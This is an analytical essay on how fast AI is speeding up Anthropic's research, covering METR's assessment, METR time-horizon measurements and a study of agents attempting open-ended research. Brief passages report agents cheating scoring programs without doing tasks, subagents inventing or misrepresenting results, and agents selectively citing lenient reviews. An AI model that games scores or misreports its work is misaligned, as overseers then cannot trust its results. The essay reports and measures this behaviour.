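The exact factor matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has read only the public version.

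That is probably a fair reading, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of earlier years, while the assessment uses a period that may have been slow. The same progress would fall short of a factor of two against a faster baseline.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of that report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

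METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disputes the impression that the threshold was still some way off, because those models had plausibly crossed it already. The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 from one of 2.03, so a company that waits until it is sure it has reached two will act late.

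### Why Epoch's public index looks steady

Progress looks steadier to anyone who follows only public models. Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its index has risen fairly steadily since then, and Epoch estimates that the best score grew by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) uses a chart by Naam to argue that even Anthropic's Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on this index.

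Unreleased models could account for some of the difference, because the public index can't include them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three such models (Models 2, 3 and 4 in the assessment) between July and October.

Delay alone does not hide an acceleration, though. If every model comes out six months after its training ends, the public curve has the same shape as the private one, six months later. The public curve looks steady only until the models that would bend it upwards are released. If the claim is right, Anthropic's scores on Epoch's index should rise faster than they did before October 2025 once it releases models as strong as these. If they don't, the acceleration was specific to Anthropic's index.

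The unreleased models also seem to explain only a small part of the gap. The documentation for Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, already gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's estimate is 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher because it includes newer models. Those models therefore raised the estimate by only 0.2.

The two trends may differ because Epoch's follows the best model from any company, whereas the AECI trend follows only Anthropic's models. If Anthropic has been catching up with or overtaking its rivals, its trend is steeper than the frontier's. The indices may also use different benchmarks.

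The models trained after Mythos lie on the same steep line, which makes it less likely that Mythos was a one-time jump, though three models over a few months are a short series. Zvi observes that with released models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would be 1.2. Anthropic is therefore progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI.

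This estimate is much harder to check than the pace itself. The published scores show a change, but METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, as Cotra notes. Other causes probably played a large part when the faster pace began in late 2025, so the claim is that AI has since replaced them as the main cause, which outsiders can't confirm from the public figures.

Anthropic's staff mostly use its models as assistants. The company's researchers told METR that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they described "signs of life". So Anthropic was accelerating through self-improvement in the loose sense, with people still directing the work.

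The staff's own estimates are far higher than a factor of two. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

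In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a problematic framing. METR's own trials show that AI's effect on developers' speed is hard to measure. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) writes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but the newer data are weak, partly because the trial paid $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150 and so attracted a different mix of developers.

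Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, it would be compatible with a doubled pace, and Amdahl's law gives one way to reconcile the two. Suppose some amount of progress used to take 100 days, and AI makes staff 12 times as fast at work that filled 55 of those days. That work now takes less than five days. The other 45 days, spent, for example, waiting for experiments and training runs, are unchanged, so the total is about 50 days and the pace has doubled.

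Cotra reaches a similar figure in a different way. If half of the earlier progress came from training computation and half from better algorithms, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If two thirds came from algorithms, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

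Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally to finding better algorithms, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so staff would need to work four to nine times as fast. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that Anthropic now needs a speed-up of perhaps ten times. This would be as if each employee lived through ten days for every day that passes outside the company, and she adds that having ten times as many employees would not achieve the same effect.

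This is close to the 12 times that staff report, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. Cotra's estimate depends on several assumptions, any of which could change it substantially, and the staff may be exaggerating. In April, when a survey put the gain at four times, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence guess that this was equivalent to speeding up everyone's work by only 1.55 times. If staff still overstate the gain by the same proportion, 12 times becomes about 4.7, which is near the bottom of Cotra's range of four to nine and would make a doubled pace only just possible.

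### Claude "leads" a quarter of the work

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role, so the figures would be too high if Claude tends to overrate it.

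Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied that month that delegated tasks do not add up to faster progress. The arithmetic of Amdahl's law supports him. If Claude led 26% of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and did all of it instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude took as long as a person, the work would speed up only if people used the time they saved for something that mattered. And delegating tasks that were not holding up other work does not speed up progress, no matter how many are delegated.

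Figures on code have the same limitation. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, but that is weak evidence of how much sooner anything is finished. The amount of code is slightly more informative. Anthropic reported that each contributor merges eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, from July 2026, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain for the company as a whole would be smaller.

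Narayanan's objection applies much less strongly to the November assessment, because the AECI scores the models that research produces, while an automation index measures what goes into the research. If those scores are rising twice as fast, progress on checkable tasks has sped up, regardless of who did the work. His objection would then concern only the cause of the speedup, which is explained in the redacted pages.

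The two sets of figures are also consistent. Work led by Claude could supply at most a factor of 1.35, so most of a doubling would have to come from help with work that people still lead. Anthropic's researchers told the team much the same.

According to Zvi, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, extrapolates the index to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches half of the work by February 2027 and all of it in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points is already above 90% by February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is of a different kind, such as deciding which research direction deserves the company's largest training run.

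### Missing bottlenecks

The assessment also bears on whether the pace will increase again. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back within the next 12 months. The team had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks looked serious for a while or why the team changed its mind.

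A doubled pace is compatible with very different futures, so it matters a great deal whether the team is right. The table continues the two calculations above. The first follows Amdahl's law, with AI speeding up 55% of the work. The second uses Cotra's assumptions, with half of the earlier progress coming from algorithms, and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

| How much faster staff work | Pace under Amdahl's law | Pace under Cotra's assumptions |
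|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 times | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | Unlimited |

The first two rows correspond to what staff reported for Mythos 5 and for the newest internal model. In those rows, the two calculations differ too little for the AECI to detect. But under the first calculation, Anthropic has already had almost all the acceleration it will get until it changes how it works, while under the second, most of it is still to come.

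Some evidence favours the second. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, extra labour could at most double research output. By Cotra's arithmetic, algorithms must improve two and a half to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If Anthropic has achieved this through AI labour, computing power can't limit research as tightly as an elasticity of 0.5 implies. Such a speedup would be even harder to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which nothing replaces a full-scale experiment.

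This conclusion might not hold, for two reasons. Anthropic may have expanded its computing power for experiments faster than before, since the published finding rules out faster growth only for training. Or AI may be choosing or designing experiments better, so that the company learns more from the same chips. That would be a real gain from AI, but it would show only that the company had got around the bottleneck for now, not that computing power no longer mattered.

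Twelve months is also a short horizon for judging whether chips and electricity will limit progress. A shortage of new power stations could leave Anthropic unaffected for a year and still slow it down badly in 2029. But if the doubled pace continues, those 12 months will bring another two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and more if the pace rises again.

### Ahead of AI 2027, or behind it?

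*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how a fictional company automates its research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Zvi places Anthropic's doubled pace several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

Comparing the figures requires a conversion, because the scenario counts only progress in algorithms. Its fictional company improves algorithms 50% faster with AI's help in early 2026, twice as fast by the end of that year, three times as fast in January 2027 and four times as fast in March. By Cotra's arithmetic, doubling the pace of overall progress corresponds to improving algorithms two and a half to three times as fast. Anthropic would thus have reached roughly the scenario's January 2027 speedup in October 2026.

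The comparison is less striking once the uncertainty is included. If the true acceleration is 1.3, algorithms are improving about one and a half times as fast, the rate projected for early 2026 in the scenario, so Anthropic would be behind schedule. If it is 3, they are improving four to five times as fast, and Anthropic would be at least five months ahead. These conversions also attribute the whole speed-up to AI, whereas METR attributes closer to 80% of it.

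Cotra goes further than the scenario. She thinks that if the acceleration compounds, with better AI helping researchers build still better AI even sooner, what she calls a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation requires the second column of the table to hold far beyond the observed range, and gains on checkable tasks to carry over to research as a whole.

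Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Real work at these companies is messier than benchmark tasks, and the tasks AI can complete there are much shorter. The length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected, and the gap was widening.

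This doesn't refute the November assessment, because an assistant that reliably handles only short tasks can still speed up a researcher who gives it dozens of them a day and checks the results, which is largely how Anthropic's staff say they work. Naam's data are stronger evidence against the later chapters of *AI 2027*, where AI systems run long projects without people. If AI can't yet be trusted with a long stretch of real research, people still have to supervise it, and the time they need is a limit of the kind in the first column of the table.

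Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as promising, on the day of the assessment, that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stands against its threshold. Figures on the length of real research tasks Claude can complete, and on how often someone has to step in, would help settle the disagreement more than another estimate of the AECI's growth.

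## METR's time horizons: long tasks and reliability

Cotra and Naam disagree partly about how long a task an AI can finish without help. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this, and it has grown roughly exponentially for years. But METR's chart usually shows the length of tasks that an AI completes half the time, and few employers would delegate a day's work at that success rate. The time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher.

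### How METR builds a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

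The AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the AI's success rate against the logarithm of task length, and finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The people METR pays know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code might need much less time. The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

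### The trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The table uses values from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the previous model |
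|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The doubling times shrink from row to row, as they would on the way to a mathematical singularity. But Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The last doubling time would be about eight months at the low end of that range and under six weeks at the high end. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Growth has sped up since 2023, but the last row is too uncertain to show whether it is still speeding up. METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, the kind that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted much better. That comparison ended with the models of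 March 2025, before most of the acceleration.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates, at 16 hours or more. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours because the model solved too many of the hardest ones.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore adds tasks that would take people far longer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the earlier pace as a doubling every four months. It also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

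A doubling every four months means eightfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about an earlier update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing power for training. A company can easily increase the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning tenfold when that amount is small, but not when it is already much of the company's total. The argument is plausible, but the November update, as Newsroom America describes it, shows no slowdown yet.

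### Compounding errors

If a single failed step ruins a 20-step task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task 82% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it only 36% of the time. On a two-step task, the same agents would succeed 98% and 90% of the time, so a short trial reveals little about how they will do on long work.

The philosopher Toby Ord used this idea to model METR's results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he models an agent as having a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it takes a human. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, like radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing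 two days' work.

The half-life determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. In the model, halving the failure rate doubles both the 50% and 80% horizons, which explains why METR found nearly the same doubling time for the two.

When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25, which Ord reasonably considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data.

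Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's time horizons for it, on the original set of tasks, as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. From the 50% horizon, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. Under the model, an agent with a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes should fail 6% of 27-minute tasks, but Opus 4.5 failed about 20%.

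Noise may account for part of the gap. METR's upper limit for the 50% reading was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's tasks, finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's smooth curve doesn't capture the kink, and the 80% reading falls right next to it.

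### Hard tasks and easy tasks

If the gap is real, it could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. But Ord had pointed out in a footnote that each task may instead have a constant failure rate, with some tasks much harder per minute than others.

Suppose that 40% of tasks are hard for Opus 4.5, with a half-life of 29 minutes, and 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18¼ hours. Overall, it would then succeed on 80% of tasks that are 27 minutes long and 50% of those that are 4 hours 49 minutes long, as METR measured. Almost all the failures at 27 minutes would be on hard tasks. At nearly five hours, it would fail almost every hard task but complete more than 80% of the easy ones.

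This mixture is invented, and many others would fit too. Their results differ widely at high success rates, as the table shows. The middle column extends a curve of METR's type through the two measured points.

| Success rate | Ord's model, one half-life | METR's type of curve | Mixture of hard and easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min | 27 min |
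| 90% | 44 min | 7 min | 11 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds | 1 min |

Nobody has measured the 99% horizon in the bottom row. METR does not report one because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The estimates therefore range from seconds to minutes, even though this success rate matters most to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

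There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on each task.

If the agent succeeds at the mixed tasks half the time, a second attempt raises its overall chance of at least one success from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if every attempt were an independent coin toss. More attempts can't raise it above about 67%. But a company that learns which tasks belong to the reliable third can safely hand those to the agent. The obstacle for such a company is predicting where the agent will fail, which may be easier to overcome than random failure.

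### Can agents escape by correcting their mistakes?

An agent that checks its work will do better. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps, but notices four-fifths of its mistakes and redoes those steps until they look right, about 1% of its steps still end up wrong. Its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 81%. But it still follows Ord's model, with a longer half-life, so it would almost certainly fail over 1,000 steps.

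Perfect checks help far more. If the agent notices every mistake and can try each step up to three times, only one step in 8,000 fails, and the agent completes a 1,000-step task 88% of the time.

Some real projects come close to this. An agent that rewrites an existing program can run the old and new versions and compare the results. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that where progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a member of METR's staff, mentions a web browser and a C compiler that agents built imperfectly, but better than a simple reading of their time horizons would have suggested.

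An agent would depart from Ord's model altogether only if its failure rate fell as it worked. This could happen if most failures came early, for example from misunderstanding the instructions, or if later work let the agent fix earlier mistakes. People's failure rates may fall this way. In METR's data, human success was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, it would have dropped to 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's article gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he added that a mixture of strong and weak participants would produce the same pattern.

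Ord has since changed his mind about agents. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that they "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao shows that METR's curves can't support this conclusion, because a curve that compares different tasks looks the same whether the failure rate falls during each task or the tasks simply differ in difficulty.

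Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. If the failure rate is constant during a run, agents should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as they succeed in a single run of a similar two-hour task. If the failure rate falls as a run goes on, the single two-hour run is less risky than the two one-hour runs, so an equally risky single task would be longer than two hours.

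Zhao applied this test to METR's public data. For the five frontier models in the original set of tasks, the matching task was less than twice as long, which counts against the idea that agents get safer as they go. The test assumes, among other things, that runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a continuation of a short one. In METR's newer set of tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao notes that a weak link between human time and difficulty could produce the same result as a rising failure rate. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell the two apart.

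Agents do recover from some mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues list agents' growing ability to do this among the main reasons that horizons have lengthened. But there is little evidence that agents are less likely to fail later in a task than at the beginning. Differences between tasks are the better explanation for Opus 4.5's gap.

### Few long tasks, tidy instructions and cheating

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January expansion from 170 to 228 tasks. This raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still very few for judging whether an AI can do a day's work.

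*How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, counts only six tasks of two to four hours in METR's original set, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen its models' horizons by training them on such contests. METR has since added tasks, but the example shows how much a horizon can depend on one narrow skill.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR also averages only successful attempts, so the time for a task that most people fail reflects only the few who succeeded. A typical professional might need longer, or never finish.

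Witkin also thinks the chart is a poor guide to real work because the tasks are too unrealistic, and he quotes METR's own list of differences. A program can score every task, the AI never has to coordinate with anyone, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks have penalties for mistakes. Automatic scoring alone can make a large difference. METR reported in a March 2026 research note that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a well-known coding benchmark.

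These objections cast more doubt on the length of the horizon than on its growth rate. If half of all successes were unusable every year, the horizon would be shorter but would grow at the same rate. But heavy training on checkable tasks, which may have inflated the figure for Anthropic's acceleration, could also steepen this trend.

Cheating is the most striking source of uncertainty in these estimates. An agent cheats when it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer. In June 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The low figure is the better guide to useful work, since an employer gains nothing from a faked result.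 But counting every cheated run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating.

### Computer use

Most of METR's tasks involve code. Office work often means clicking through several programs, each with its own menus and pop-up windows, and an agent has to interpret the screen after every action. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tests agents on 108 professional workflows. The median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours. Agents need more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version of the benchmark.

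That change raises the reliability each step needs. If no mistake can be repaired, an agent must get each step right 97.7% of the time to finish half of its 30-step tasks. To finish half of its 250-step tasks, it needs 99.7% reliability per step, and to finish 80% of them, it needs 99.9%.

OSWorld 2.0 gives both a full-completion score, which counts a workflow only if everything is right, and a partial score, the average share of the available points. Partial scores look much better because they add up successes where full completion multiplies them. Suppose a workflow has 20 requirements and the agent meets each one 80% of the time. Its partial score is 80%, and it completes the whole workflow about 1% of the time. (Real failures tend to come together, which makes the difference smaller.)

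Whether the partial score or the full-completion score is more useful depends on the work. A half-sorted set of files saves someone half the sorting. A payment with the right amount, date and reference but the wrong account number scores three out of four and is worse than no payment. Partial scores can also rise a long way before full completion moves much, so slow progress on full completion could end rather suddenly. In the example, raising the success rate per requirement from 80% to 90% adds ten points to the partial score but brings full completion only to 12%. Raising it from 95% to 99% takes full completion from 36% to 82%.

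*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of failure that Yuan and colleagues analysed: losing track of constraints, mishandling information from earlier steps, missing parts of the program's state that the screen does not show, and failing to verify the result. None of these involves clicking in the wrong place, and all four become more likely in longer tasks.

Newer systems try to avoid some of these problems by changing the agent's tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets an agent run commands and scripts on the same virtual computer, while most of the official baseline systems could use only the mouse and keyboard. This is sensible, since one script can replace dozens of clicks, but a higher score may then come from skipping steps rather than doing each one more reliably. The model that does the work also simulates the user who answers its questions and serves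 as the evaluator. A model's judgement decides only about 12% of the OSWorld 2.0 score, so any bias towards its own work would have a limited effect.

### Growth and dependability

Marcus argued in May that a chart with a 50% success threshold does not address reliability "at all", and that Mythos had plenty of room for improvement at 80%. He was right about the second point, since Naam puts Mythos at about four hours on METR's 80% chart, a quarter or less of its 50% horizon. But the 80% horizon is growing fast too, though from a much lower level. Four hours is about nine times the 27 minutes METR measured for Opus 4.5 only months earlier, although the true ratio may be smaller because the two measurements come from different sets of tasks.

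If horizons at different success rates double at the same pace, the higher-reliability horizons lag the 50% horizon by a fixed number of doublings. In Ord's model, the 80% horizon lags by 1.6 doublings, or about six and a half months at the recent pace, and the 99% horizon lags by six doublings, or two years. On the steeper curve through Opus 4.5's two readings, the 99% horizon lags by eleven doublings, or nearly four years. A laboratory that wanted to leave a week-long research project to an AI, with no one to catch its mistakes, could wait years after the 50% horizon reached a week. The delay would be shorter if growth sped up and longer if it slowed.

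It is much less certain whether both horizons keep the same pace on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is consistent with exponential growth. But a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks means the 50% horizon was probably no more than about three hours, far below METR's 16 hours for a model from the spring.

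At 80% reliability, Naam calculates a time horizon of only about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes for Google. Horizons on the benchmark trend would be 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this difference may come from how task length is measured. Experts can work up to ten times as fast in their own field as the people METR pays, so a task that counts as 16 minutes inside OpenAI might count as more than two and a half hours on METR's chart. The messiness of real work would then have to explain the remaining factor of three or four.

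If the 80% horizon inside OpenAI keeps growing as slowly as Naam found between June and October, the delay between occasional and dependable success will lengthen, and people will have to keep checking most of what agents do even as agents sometimes complete longer tasks. But the data cover only five months, and the work researchers delegate changes as agents improve. The kind of work also matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

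## Agents given open-ended research questions

When OpenAI's agents finish a research task of a few hours, a person has usually decided that the task was worth doing. An AI that produced its successor without human direction would have to make such decisions itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two real research questions and six days to answer each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but made little progress on either question. (The group includes Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that delegated tasks don't add up to faster progress.)

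### Shadow evaluations

Most tests of AI research use a score that a program can compute, such as how quickly a small model trains. An agent can raise such a score without deciding what to investigate. Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them. This tests open-ended work, but the verdicts are unreliable. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits six has an 82% chance of at least one acceptance.

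In a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing for a conference. They have spent months on the same question, so they are likely to notice weak reasoning that another reviewer would miss.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, from a team that included David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, examines whether researchers can break down a language model's "personality" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The TabPFN paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and others, concerns models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models become less accurate, without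 warning, when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this type of model.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use tools and start subagents, which are other instances of the model with their own tasks. Each agent had $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for renting graphics processors (GPUs), a computer with full web access, and 120 hours, which the team later extended by 24. It could check its remaining time and money at any point. It could also get criticism from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper. The original authors helped set the budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches.

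### From the literature search to rejection

The early stages went well. The literature reviews impressed Africa and Nguyen, who also found that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. The agents then ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found and fixed the fault. This surprised the team's collaborators, nearly all of whom had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

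The agents' problems began during exploration. Agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too early, so the team told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing anything, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The Personas agent planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it tried one, got some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours.

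The agents rejected these ideas based on small tests, often with artificial or hand-picked data. If a test is so small that it detects a good idea only 30% of the time, an agent that runs it once will reject the idea 70% of the time. The agents also began with their most ambitious ideas, so each hasty rejection left them with less interesting ones.

The agents next failed in drawing conclusions from their experiments. After its attempts failed, the TabPFN agent wrote a paper claiming that no signal inside the model gives an advantage in detecting harmful changes. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work, so its observations were probably right, but its conclusion also covered every signal it hadn't tried.

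The Personas agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. Africa called this measure "potentially circular" because a model could score well by picking up only the vocabulary.

The agents received plenty of criticism, but it did not correct the direction of their research. In fifteen rounds of review, the reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. One described the Personas agent's traits as "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case". But the agents gave serious objections about the same weight as the many minor ones, and mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One of the outside tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendations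 in their final reports.

The agents did respond to some criticism with real work. After a poor first review, the Personas agent compared its method with a rival method with the same training budget. The comparison overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent reported this. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers look better. Subagents did invent or misrepresent results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

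Neither agent started over, though each had enough money left to give the question to a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed approach. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

The agents also lost track of their instructions as the days passed. An agent on a long project has to compress its record of earlier work to make room for new material, and instructions can be lost when it does. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

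| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent settled on a direction | After 5 hours, with 42 planned | 40 hours earlier than planned |
| Share of the $3,000 it spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References in its paper (in the original paper) | 16 (52) | 36 (69) |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Overall score, out of 6 | 2 ("Reject") | 1 ("Strong Reject") |

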